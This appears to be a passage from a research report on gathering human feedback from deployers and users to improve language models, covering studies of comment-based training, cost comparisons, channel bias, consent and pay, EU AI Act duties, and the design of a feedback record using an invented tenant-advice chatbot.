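Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about real comments. They used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were testing chatbots, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They looked for answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using only the user's original request and the other also using the old answer and the complaint.

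A reward model that was given the complaint preferred the replacement that used it in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases. Those figures fell to 19% and 9% when the model wasn't given the complaint. Some of that drop is expected, because a reward model that isn't given a request to label a graph's axis has no basis for rewarding the label.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the complaint, because the version that used the complaint started from a weaker model's answer, while the other started from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by starting both revisions from the same wrong answer.

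Liu and colleagues then trained two models, Vicuna and Mistral, with 7 billion weights each, on the replacements. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna / Mistral |
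| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Good-or-bad labels only | 6.15 / 5.08 | 24.3 / 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaints | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

Training on answers revised with the complaints beat training on good-or-bad labels in three of the four comparisons. But GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote the revised answers, while training on the labels used only the original answers. The last two rows are a fairer test of what a complaint's content adds, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the new answers in both. Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its untrained score. With LMSYS data, both models also scored lower on WildBench when the complaints were used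 than when they were trained on new answers to the same requests. On MT-Bench, using the complaints helped Vicuna slightly and made almost no difference to Mistral.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow instructions less closely. Bias in the GPT-4 judge could also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same judge scored the models trained with complaints higher on MT-Bench.

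The training data also contained errors that users did not cause. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints automatically, and compared its labels with their own on fully annotated conversations. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it missed 64% of the feedback in those conversations. Unlike Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the researchers did not remove requests that reflected one person's taste.

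The two studies are compatible. A model can use an accurate comment to correct a specific answer, even though complaints extracted automatically from chat logs can make poor training data. Neither study tested training on comments from people who know the right answer and deliberately report a fault, as a caseworker would.

Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were praising models for complying with harmful requests. A thumbs-up on such an answer would reward behaviour that the developer wants to prevent.

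### Adding reasons to preference labels

A few studies add reasons to ordinary preferences while keeping the amount of data or annotation time roughly equal. The experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues comes closest to a comparison at equal annotation time, since highlighting passages and ticking reasons took only 9% longer than choosing between two answers. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers in response to the highlights, then trained the same model to prefer the revised versions. The model improved without imitating a stronger one, because it wrote the revisions itself.

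Human annotators compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the annotators' choices to Elo scores, where a larger gap means the higher-scoring model is more likely to be preferred. The model trained on 277 ordinary preference pairs scored 1465, and the one trained on 277 pairs made from successive revisions scored 1620. With a gap of 155 points, annotators would be expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 71% of the time. Using all 1,303 revision pairs raised the score only slightly, to 1634.

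These estimates are imprecise because they come from 263 comparisons among seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between ordinary preferences and the best model runs from 4 to 247 points. Annotators mostly ticked reasons from a list, and written comments would probably take longer.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added written reasons to preference pairs, but had a language model write them. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a second term:

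loss = DPO loss − γ log π(reason | prompt, which answer won)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the reason, and γ sets how much that term counts. The model therefore learns to explain each preference as well as to favour the chosen answer. Trained with reasons, it matched ordinary DPO using as little as a third of the data. With equal data, its win rate against the starting model rose by 8–9%.

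A model wrote the reasons after seeing which answer people preferred, so the reasons contained no further information from those people. The gain came from making existing information easier to learn. An experiment with human-written reasons therefore needs machine-written ones as a control to show that asking people was worthwhile. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding human critiques to preference labels raised reward models' average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.8%.

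Comments and comparisons can also complement each other. Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on summaries revised in response to human comments, had it write 64 candidates for each post, and used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick one. Human evaluators preferred the result to summaries written by people about 51% of the time, and the combination did better than either kind of feedback alone. It also used more annotation, so the experiment doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of annotation hours between the two.

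### How much more a comment must yield

If a rating takes one minute and a comment takes six, ten hours of work could produce 600 ratings or 100 comments. If each additional rating or comment is as useful as the one before it, a comment has to be as useful as six ratings to justify the extra time.

Additional reports usually become less valuable, which changes the comparison. Suppose the improvement from n ratings is a·n^b, where a is a constant and b is 1 if returns don't diminish and less than 1 if they do. Suppose also that the same number of comments produces g times as much improvement. If a comment takes k times as long as a rating, the same hours produce n/k comments, and comments break even when

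g · a · (n/k)^b = a · n^b, so g = k^b

With k = 6 and no diminishing returns, comments must produce six times the improvement of an equal number of ratings. With b = 0.5, they must produce only √6 (about 2.4) times the improvement.

| Task | Time relative to a simple choice (k) | Gain needed if b = 1 | Gain needed if b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged reasons on long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 1.09 | 1.09 times | 1.04 times |
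| Comments on short summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | 2.97 | 2.97 times | 1.72 times |
| Six-minute comment, one-minute rating (assumed) | 6 | 6 times | 2.45 times |

The ratio depends mainly on whether the rater has already read the answer. Annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took about 56 seconds to read and judge each item, so reading can take up most of the time spent on a rating. A caseworker who has already read the answer might take two seconds to click a rating and two minutes to write a comment, which would make k 60.

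The planted-error experiment allows a rough test of the case where a comment takes six times as long as a rating. For the small model, each full comment produced about three times as many additional repairs as a bare "wrong". Ten hours of ratings would therefore lead to about 62 additional repairs, compared with 32 from ten hours of comments. On this measure, comments would not be worth the extra time.

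That calculation assumes 600 wrong answers are available to rate. If the charity sees only 100, rating all of them yields about 10 additional repairs and commenting on all of them yields 32, and the time saved by rating can't be spent on more ratings. A comment can also apply to more than one answer. If the same explanation of the 14-day rule corrected two tenants' answers, comments would repair about as many answers as ratings in the same total time, even if each comment took six times as long as a rating.

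Reviewers can save time by commenting only on wrong answers. If a rating takes one minute, a comment takes six, and one answer in ten is wrong, rating 100 answers and commenting on the wrong ones would take 2 hours 40 minutes. Commenting on all 100 would take ten hours.

### A fair head-to-head test

No study described here gives the same deployer staff equal time to produce ratings or comments and then measures the trained models with human judges. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which compared scores with rankings, offers a useful starting point. It assigned 13 annotators to each form of feedback, paid both groups $18 an hour, and had four people assess every item. A fair test of comments could work as follows:

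1. Put prompts and answers from a deployer's service in one random order, and assign qualified staff at random to rate or comment. Both groups start at the top of the same list and work for the same number of hours, including reading time. The rating group will get further, which is the advantage that the experiment needs to measure.
2. Train copies of the same model on each set of feedback, with equal computing time and equal effort spent tuning each method. Repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs.
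3. Train additional copies on the comments reduced to good-or-bad labels, and on machine-written comments about the same answers. The first control shows what the text adds when the people and examples stay the same, and the second shows whether human comments add anything a model could not have written.
4. Have experts check answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The prompts need to include both the reported faults and unrelated tasks, since training on complaints helped on one benchmark and hurt on another in the study by Liu and colleagues.

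The experts need specific questions, such as whether an answer gives the right deadline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing long technical answers as a whole was prohibitively difficult for human annotators. The experts would also need to assess about 1,350 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong answers from 10% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level.

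## Choosing whom to ask and through which channel

A developer that opens a feedback page and waits will hear mostly from enthusiasts and its largest customers. A large customer may have staff who test the model and a named contact at the developer who answers emails, while a small housing charity usually has neither.

A few large deployers can send most of the reports even when small deployers handle as much traffic. Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers. Ten large ones handle 100,000 conversations a month each, and 990 small ones handle 1,000 each, so each group accounts for about half of the traffic. In both groups, 1% of conversations contain a wrong answer. If the large deployers report 5% of those conversations and the small ones report 0.5%, the developer gets about 500 reports a month from the ten large deployers and 50 from the other 990.

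Early customers can have a lasting influence too, as they did on InstructGPT.

### Recruiting deployers on purpose

The alternative is to pick deployers from the customer list and invite them. The characteristics that matter most are sector, language, size, and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, offers a rough starting point for judging potential harm. It classes certain uses as high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services among its examples. The high-risk class leaves out some serious cases, probably including a chatbot that tells tenants their eviction deadlines.

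A developer can rarely cover every combination. Eight sectors, six languages, three sizes and three levels of severity make 432 combinations, and a developer might have the staff to work closely with only 40 deployers. It can still include each sector and each language at least once, and choose at random within those groups so that the keenest customers don't take all the places.

Random choice alone tends to miss rare faults. If a share p of deployers has a fault, the chance that a random sample of n deployers includes at least one of them is

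1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 40 deployers has an 87% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that affects 5% of deployers, but only a 33% chance if the fault affects 1%. If that 1% consists of the services that answer tenants in Somali, reserving one place for such a service is enough to reach someone who can see the fault. The developer then has to remember that it invited Somali-language services deliberately, so their share of the reports does not show how common the fault is among all deployers.

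Who gives the feedback within each organisation also matters. The developer's usual contact is likely to be the person who bought the software or connected it to the website, while the caseworker who reads the model's answers and knows the rules may never have heard of the developer. An umbrella body can collect reports from many very small deployers at once, though it may leave out complaints that embarrass those deployers.

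### People who leave stop reporting

When a system fails people, they tend to stop using it and then stop complaining about it. In the constructed charity example, suppose 900 tenants have the common kind of tenancy, 100 have a rarer kind, and each asks the chatbot one question a month. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second. Half of the people who get a wrong answer never come back, and nobody new joins.

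| | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common tenancy: users | 900 | 793 | 681 |
| Common tenancy: wrong answers | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Rarer tenancy: users | 100 | 33 | 9 |
| Rarer tenancy: wrong answers | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 8.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The model is just as bad in month 12 as in month 1, but the error rate has fallen by more than a third and complaints from the rarer tenancy have almost disappeared. A charity that watched only those numbers would conclude that the fault was going away.

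Deployers also leave when a model doesn't work well for them. For example, a charity that finds that the model performs poorly in Somali may switch it off for Somali speakers or cancel the contract. The developer then hears only from the services where the model works.

The developer can ask every deployer that cancels or turns off a feature what went wrong. The charity can ask tenants at its front desk whether they tried the chatbot first. It can also pick 50 tenants at the start and phone them three months later, whether or not they still use the chatbot. If one group's use drops without complaints, that is a reason to start phoning. The answers also help the developer adjust its counts for missing reports.

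### What each channel yields and misses

The comparison below rests on how each channel works. None of the studies described so far has run the six side by side.

| Channel | What it yields | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-product form | The exact prompt, answer and model version, recorded on the spot | Faults that people discover later, people who have left, anyone who isn't a user |
| Support tickets | Problems serious enough to need a reply, with someone to question further | Faults that people put up with or work around |
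| Partner programme with early access to models | Faults on real work before release, and comparisons with the old version | Small organisations, and problems that appear only at full scale |
| Scheduled interviews | Causes, workarounds and faults that staff no longer bother to report | Exact wording, and anything the interviewee has forgotten |
| Shared test set | The same check on every new version | Faults that nobody has found yet, and rules that have changed since |
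| Community workshop | Harm to people who never use the system, and disagreement about what a good answer is | Logs, model versions and how often a fault occurs |

The tenant in the constructed example found the error a week later, so she could report it through an in-product form only if she could reopen the old conversation and mark the answer there. Her children appear only in the workshop or in an interview with a caseworker who has met them.

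Partner programmes are probably the most useful channel to a developer and the most skewed. A partner needs spare staff to test an unfinished model, which makes it less like the average deployer, and it may be less inclined to complain because it wants to keep its early access. One safeguard is to reserve some places for organisations with no commercial importance to the developer and pay them to take part.

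Developers can also use the channels in sequence. A developer might learn in an interview that caseworkers no longer trust any date the chatbot gives. The developer can then search the in-product reports for wrong dates and turn the confirmed errors into test questions for the next version.

### Evaluations that communities build

A workshop can produce a test as well as a list of complaints. Tenants describe situations where a wrong answer would hurt them and write the questions as they would ask them, in their own language. A housing lawyer or caseworker decides what a correct answer must contain. The developer then runs each new version of the model on the questions, and the group judges whether the results are good enough.

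Collecting and checking 100 test questions takes a moderate amount of time. If 20 tenants each spend three hours and write five questions, and a caseworker spends 15 minutes checking each question, the total is 85 hours. The group should keep some of the questions private, because answers to questions on a public leaderboard can end up in training data, and the model may then pass without having learned the rule.

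The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, available online in a copy from the Future of Life Institute, lists "community-driven model evaluations" and frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders as examples of monitoring after release. Another measure suggests consulting communities about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

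There is little public evidence that any of these approaches improves models. None of the studies described so far counts the faults reported through a partner programme or workshop, or traces a deployer's report through to a corrected model. Naming a programme's partners shows who had access, but it doesn't show what changed as a result.

The Code will do little to fill the gap. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code's safety part for asking developers to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only under limited conditions. Developers could supply better evidence themselves by publishing how many deployers they asked, how many answered (by size and language), how many distinct faults they found and how many they fixed.

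### Consent, confidentiality and pay

A tenant who asks a charity for help with an eviction notice has not agreed to let anyone train a model on her conversation. The charity needs to ask her permission separately, and to advise her just as well if she refuses. She also needs a chance to change her mind. Removing a conversation's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a dataset, so a developer could hold new reports for, say, 30 days before any training.

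The developer often doesn't need her original message. A caseworker can write a new question with an invented name, address and landlord, keeping only the facts that decide the deadline, and check that the chatbot still answers "28 days". This also protects the landlord and children she mentioned, who weren't asked for their consent.

The deployer has its own secrets, such as its instructions to the model and its internal documents. A single permission to "use feedback to improve our services" is too broad for these. The deployer should be able to give separate permissions for investigating a fault, keeping the conversation as a test, and training on it. The Code has a useful precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, developers that sign agree not to train, without express permission, on the inputs or outputs of tests run by independent outside evaluators.

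Stricter rules apply to sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. A charity might need such data to find out whether its chatbot fails disabled tenants more often. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended a narrow permission to process this data to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class. Deployers may use the data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and if artificial or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to it. A charity relying on this permission could therefore run the check itself and send the developer anonymous totals, but not the tenants' records.

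Feedback also takes time that somebody has to pay for. A caseworker who spends two hours a week on reports gives up about 100 hours a year, or nearly three working weeks. If the developer pays nothing, only organisations that can spare the time will take part. Paying by the hour is safer than paying for each accepted fault, because paying per fault rewards people for splitting one fault into several. Free use of the model costs the developer less than cash, but it is worth most to heavy users and nothing to a tenant at a workshop. Tenants on benefits may also need to know beforehand whether a payment would reduce their benefits.

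Public credit for feedback can help a community group raise money, but it could also reveal that a charity gave its clients wrong legal dates. Anyone who gives feedback should therefore choose whether to be named, and the credit should not imply that they endorse the model.

People who report a fault also need to know what the developer did about it. In a useful reply, the developer says whether it could reproduce the fault, and either what it changed and in which version, or that it plans no change and why. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give copyright holders a contact point, consider their complaints fairly and answer in good time. The Code's measure on monitoring after release does not require this for people who report wrong answers.

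### When a deployer's interests get in the way

A deployer may know about a fault and keep quiet. Reporting that its chatbot gave tenants wrong deadlines could bring claims from those tenants, questions from funders or a visit from a regulator. Managers may also be reluctant to report faults because they promised that the system would save money. Caseworkers see the faults but made no such promise, so the developer should let staff report directly, and anonymously if they wish. The developer can also promise in the contract not to use reports against the deployer when setting prices or renewing the agreement.

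Conversely, some deployers report eagerly but want changes that suit only themselves. A letting agency using the same model as the charity might complain that the chatbot tells tenants too much about challenging an eviction. Even if such a complaint is accurate, detailed and well written, acting on it could make the model worse for everybody else.

As a check, the developer can ask the reporter to declare its interest and cite the rule or document behind a correction. It can also ask a deployer on the other side of the dispute, and some of the people affected, whether they would accept the change. If the change is harmless but only one deployer wants it, that deployer can put it in its own prompt. The size of a deployer's contract should not influence how the developer handles its reports, which is easier to ensure if the people who judge the reports don't also manage the accounts.

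### What EU law requires

EU rules include some binding duties to pass information on, but most of what this section has recommended remains voluntary. This is the position in October 2026:

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system and inform its provider | Legal duty from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
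| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system after release, following a written plan | Legal duty, with an unclear start |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Legal duty since 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Developers that sign the Code | Gather information after release, considering a list of methods | Voluntary |

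The "provider" in the first two rows is the organisation responsible for the finished system, which may not be the developer of the model inside it. Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool for assessing housing-benefit claims, and sells the tool to a city council. If the council finds a fault, its duty is to inform the firm. The firm then largely determines whether the model's developer, which can change the model's weights, hears about the fault.

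The text of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out three levels of response for deployers:

- In normal use, they monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider "where relevant".
- If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk in the Act's sense, they must promptly tell the provider or distributor and the national authority, and stop using the system.
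- If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The first level leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a deployer could decide that a recurring minor error is not "relevant". The second level gives a deployer a reason not to look too closely, because it may lose the use of the system if it acts on a suspicion. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs would help when somebody discovers an error long after the conversation.

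The hypothetical charity's chatbot probably falls outside the high-risk class, because it gives advice and does not decide who is entitled to anything. If so, Article 26 would not require the charity to report the 28-day answer to anyone.

The European Union has postponed Article 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply to listed uses, such as employment and access to essential services, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the Act's core obligations unchanged. The Commission must write guidelines on applying Article 26, which could clarify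 when informing a provider is "relevant".

Article 72's status is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk systems in certain regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 72 itself but does cover the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to say which systems providers must monitor in the meantime. The amended law also drops a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

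Measure 3.5 of the Code comes closest to describing the channels in this section. Its examples include end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and the community evaluations and dialogues mentioned above. Signatories must take the examples into account but can choose among them, so no developer has to run a workshop. A signatory that builds its own products on its model must monitor the model in those products. The measure sets no equivalent requirement for other companies' products, although the Code's preamble recognises the importance of cooperating with those companies.

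The measure is also meant only to detect systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. CSET lists four that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers are also expected to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but an error as small as one charity's wrong deadline would hardly count. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. As of July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, and Meta had said it would not sign.

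Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and can show in other ways that they do. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union states that the codes grant no presumption of compliance with the Act, though developers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment. CSET, by contrast, wrote that regulators would presume signatories to be complying. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

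## Designing the feedback record

A feedback record holds one report, whichever channel it comes through. It contains the conversation, the complaint and the details the developer needs to reproduce the fault, correct it and check the correction. Software can copy the conversation and the model version into the record, so the reporter has to supply only what they alone know.

### What each field is for

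A feedback record starts with the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's exact answer. The developer needs the prompt and earlier turns to reproduce the fault, and the answer to check whether a rerun goes wrong in the same way. One rerun is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a wrong deadline appears in 30% of answers, a single rerun has a 70% chance of missing it, while the chance that ten reruns all miss it is less than 3%.

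Once a developer updates a model, they need the model version in each feedback record to tell whether the update fixed a fault or introduced it.

System instructions are the text that a deployer puts before every conversation, often with documents attached. If a charity attaches a leaflet with the wrong date, retraining the model is the wrong fix, but a developer that can't see the leaflet may try it anyway. A deployer that wants to keep its instructions secret can rerun the question without them and report whether the model still makes the error.

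Marking the faulty passage limits the damage a correction can do to the rest of the answer. Without the marking, training that makes the whole answer less likely also penalises the correct sentences.

The developer needs a description of what is wrong to sort reports into distinct faults. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. This definition suggests that the record should describe the expectation the model failed to meet. For example, "It should establish the tenancy before naming a deadline" applies to many more answers than "28 is wrong".

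The record has separate fields for why the error matters and how severe it is. The severity rating is a judgement based on the facts about consequences in the first field. The developer needs the rating to decide what to fix first and which faults should block a release, and anyone checking the rating needs to know the reason for it. Defining each severity level by a consequence, such as losing money or losing a home, probably makes different people's ratings easier to compare.

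The corrected answer serves as a training example for supervised fine-tuning. Testers can also grade new answers against it instead of needing an expert each time.

A record of how often an error occurs needs both the number of wrong answers and the total number of answers, because four wrong answers could be four out of five or four out of 5,000. Without both numbers, the developer can't estimate the total harm or tell later whether the error rate has fallen.

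The field for who is affected should name groups rather than individuals, and should include people who never use the chatbot. Without this field, the developer doesn't know whom to consult when reports conflict, or which groups' results to check separately.

Reporting forms often lack a field for a similar case in which the model's behaviour should not change. Such a case helps define the correction's scope, which is the set of situations where the new behaviour should apply. Without it, testers might confirm that the model now tells every tenant with a 14-day deadline "14 days", but miss that it gives everyone else the same answer.

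### The charity's record, filled in

The record below belongs to the constructed charity example. Type A and type B are invented names for the two kinds of tenancy.

| Field | Thumbs-down | Completed record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and context | Only if the charity forwards it | "I've had an eviction notice. How long do I have to respond?" She didn't mention her type of tenancy, and the chatbot didn't ask |
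| Answer | Only if the charity forwards it | "You have 28 days to respond", then advice on how to reply |
| Model version | Only if the charity forwards it | Exact version and date of the conversation |
| System instructions | None | "Keep answers short", plus a leaflet with both deadlines. The error also occurs without them |
| Passage at fault | None | "28 days" |
| What is wrong | None | It gives the type B deadline without establishing the type. Hers is type A, so she has 14 days |
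| Why it matters | None | She could miss the deadline and lose her home |
| Corrected answer | None | "You have 14 days for type A and 28 for type B. Which is yours? If you aren't sure, work to 14 days and call us today" |
| Severity | None | Highest of three levels: possible loss of a home |
| How often | One click | 4 of 60 eviction conversations checked that month, and 7 of 10 reruns |
| Who is affected | None | Type A tenants and their households, including children |
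| Similar case that should not change | None | A tenant who says she has type B should still hear "28 days" |

The thumbs-down alone can be used only to label the whole answer as bad or to compare it with a second answer, and neither singles out the deadline.

Both the charity and the developer can act on the completed record. The charity can add an instruction that afternoon telling the model to ask about the tenancy first. The developer can fine-tune the model on the corrected answer, or pair that answer with the original for preference training. It can also write three test questions, one for each of the two tenancy types and one in which the tenant doesn't state the type. Because the leaflet is correct and the error occurs even without it, the developer has good reason to check the model before blaming the charity's prompt.

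This tenant never said which type of tenancy she had. A model trained on the obvious correction, replacing 28 with 14, could learn to tell everyone who asks the same question that they have 14 days.

### FeedbackLogs

A complete report still doesn't record what the developer did about it. Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, proposed an early scheme that covers both. A FeedbackLog begins with a starting point, which describes the data, the model and the measures of success before anyone gives feedback. One record follows for each consultation, in three parts:

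- Elicitation: whom the developer consulted, why, and what it showed them.
- Feedback: what they said.
- Incorporation: each change the developer considered, where and when in the process it belonged, the reason for it and its measured effect.

A final summary describes the data, model and measures again, so that a reader can compare the end with the beginning.

The changes don't have to involve the model. In one log, a healthcare provider was developing an online questionnaire to decide who could get treatment for chlamydia. The provider learned that vulnerable patients might misread a question or not know the answer, so it added an "I don't know" option that led to a help screen and, in some cases, a helpline.

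Barker and colleagues advise testing changes one at a time where possible. They illustrate this with real measurements in a hypothetical scenario where an image-recognition model has to get at least 50% of a set of difficult pictures right. A larger network raises the score from 34% to 39%, a different training objective raises it to 47%, and altered training images raise it to 48%. No single change is enough, but the larger network and the altered images together reach 55%. A developer that decides not to act on feedback also has to record why, which would give it an explanation to offer the person who reported the fault.

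A FeedbackLog describes a consultation, so its template has no separate fields for an exact prompt, a faulty passage or a case that should stay the same. It would work better as a cover sheet for a fault, with the individual feedback records attached. The evidence for FeedbackLogs is also thin. The researchers interviewed three practitioners and collected three logs from industry projects, but didn't test whether keeping a log leads to better models. Two of the practitioners worried that they would have to chase colleagues for their entries.

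### Getting better comments from a form

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University and Adobe tested whether a different interface improves the feedback people write. They first interviewed 16 people about giving feedback to chatbots. Some knew what was wrong but couldn't put it into words, and many repeated the request or started again. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

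They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions of an answer, or open a panel where the model asked short questions to clarify a vague complaint. It could also suggest improvements to a comment before the user sent it. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message that evaluated or corrected an answer.

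| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Messages specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| User's rating of the final text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

People wrote more specific feedback, but the differences in clarity and in their rating of the text were small enough to be chance. Some of the extra length may be quotation, because the system added each highlighted passage to the message along with the comment.

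The study tested all the additions together, so it can't show which of them helped. Participants said the highlighting let them point to a problem without explaining where it was, and the clarifying questions drew out details. Both would be easy to add to a deployer's form. But most participants came from technology companies and universities, and each was improving a text they needed to finish. A caseworker who reports a fault to a developer doesn't get a better answer that day, so she may put in less effort.

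Other researchers have built tools for the whole process of finding and reporting faults. *WeAudit* (2025) lets users compare a model's outputs, discuss what they find and verify reports. Comparing outputs would help a caseworker fill in the field for a similar case, since they could ask the same question about both types of tenancy and see which answer is wrong. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report for a person to review.

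### Feedback that people give without being asked

Asking for feedback can interrupt people, as Liu and colleagues note, and most don't respond. Another way is to search conversations for complaints users have already made. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such remarks into five categories. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, discarded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The examples below are made up.

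| Category | What a tenant might type | Number found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat or rephrase | "I meant how long do I have to reply to the notice?" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I have 14 days with my tenancy" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Is that for my kind of tenancy?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only the second category reliably says something about the error or how to fix it, and it made up 18% of the feedback.

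To find feedback automatically, the researchers gave each conversation to Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, with a description and example of each category. The model had to copy the user's words and name the category in a fixed format. A script then discarded any result with an invalid category or words the user hadn't written.

The results were poor for individual records. The model returned 134 passages from the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 (43%) matched feedback that the annotator had marked, and only 38 of those also had the right category. It missed 43 of the 101 cases the annotator had marked. Some of the mistakes were debatable, because a follow-up question can be a complaint about a missing detail or just the next thing the user wants to know. A second person who labelled some of the same conversations agreed only fairly well with the first about what counted as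 feedback (a kappa of 0.65).

When the researchers removed the categories from the prompt, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched. When they asked the model for a confidence score from 1 to 5, it gave more than 96% of cases a 5, so the score couldn't separate good results from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues later tried the same categories with GPT-4o-mini. With the original prompt, 76% of the messages the model marked as feedback were feedback, but it found only 27% of all the feedback. Their own prompt found more but also raised more false alarms. They scored whole messages rather than passages, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

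Even manual estimates of how common this feedback is vary widely. Liu and colleagues marked the second user message as feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, while only about a third of LMSYS conversations contained any feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an automatic search that found feedback in only 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The datasets and methods differ, but such a wide range suggests that developers shouldn't use the amount of extracted feedback to measure a model's performance.

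Extraction can collect far more feedback than forms can. Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied their method to LMSYS-Chat-1M and collected 173,859 examples, of which about 75,000 would be real feedback if the accuracy held. They then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on answers that users had praised. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, it beat the original model 78% of the time. A model trained on the same number of random conversations won 75% of the time, so selecting for praise added little.

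For the charity, extraction would miss the fault, because the tenant in the constructed example believed the 28-day answer when she read it. If she typed "thank you", the system would even record positive feedback on advice that could lead to her losing her home.

The two approaches work better together. Software can search for likely complaints, and the charity can ask a caseworker to complete records for those that look serious. The charity also needs a way to report errors that nobody noticed during the conversation.

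### How records go wrong

A comment is too vague if it would fit under almost any answer. Participants using FeedbackGPT felt that it had helped them express themselves, but they still wrote comments such as "Need one more version". A follow-up question about which words are wrong, or what the answer should have said, is more useful than a larger text box. The box only needs room for a few sentences, which is about the length of the comments in HelpSteer3.

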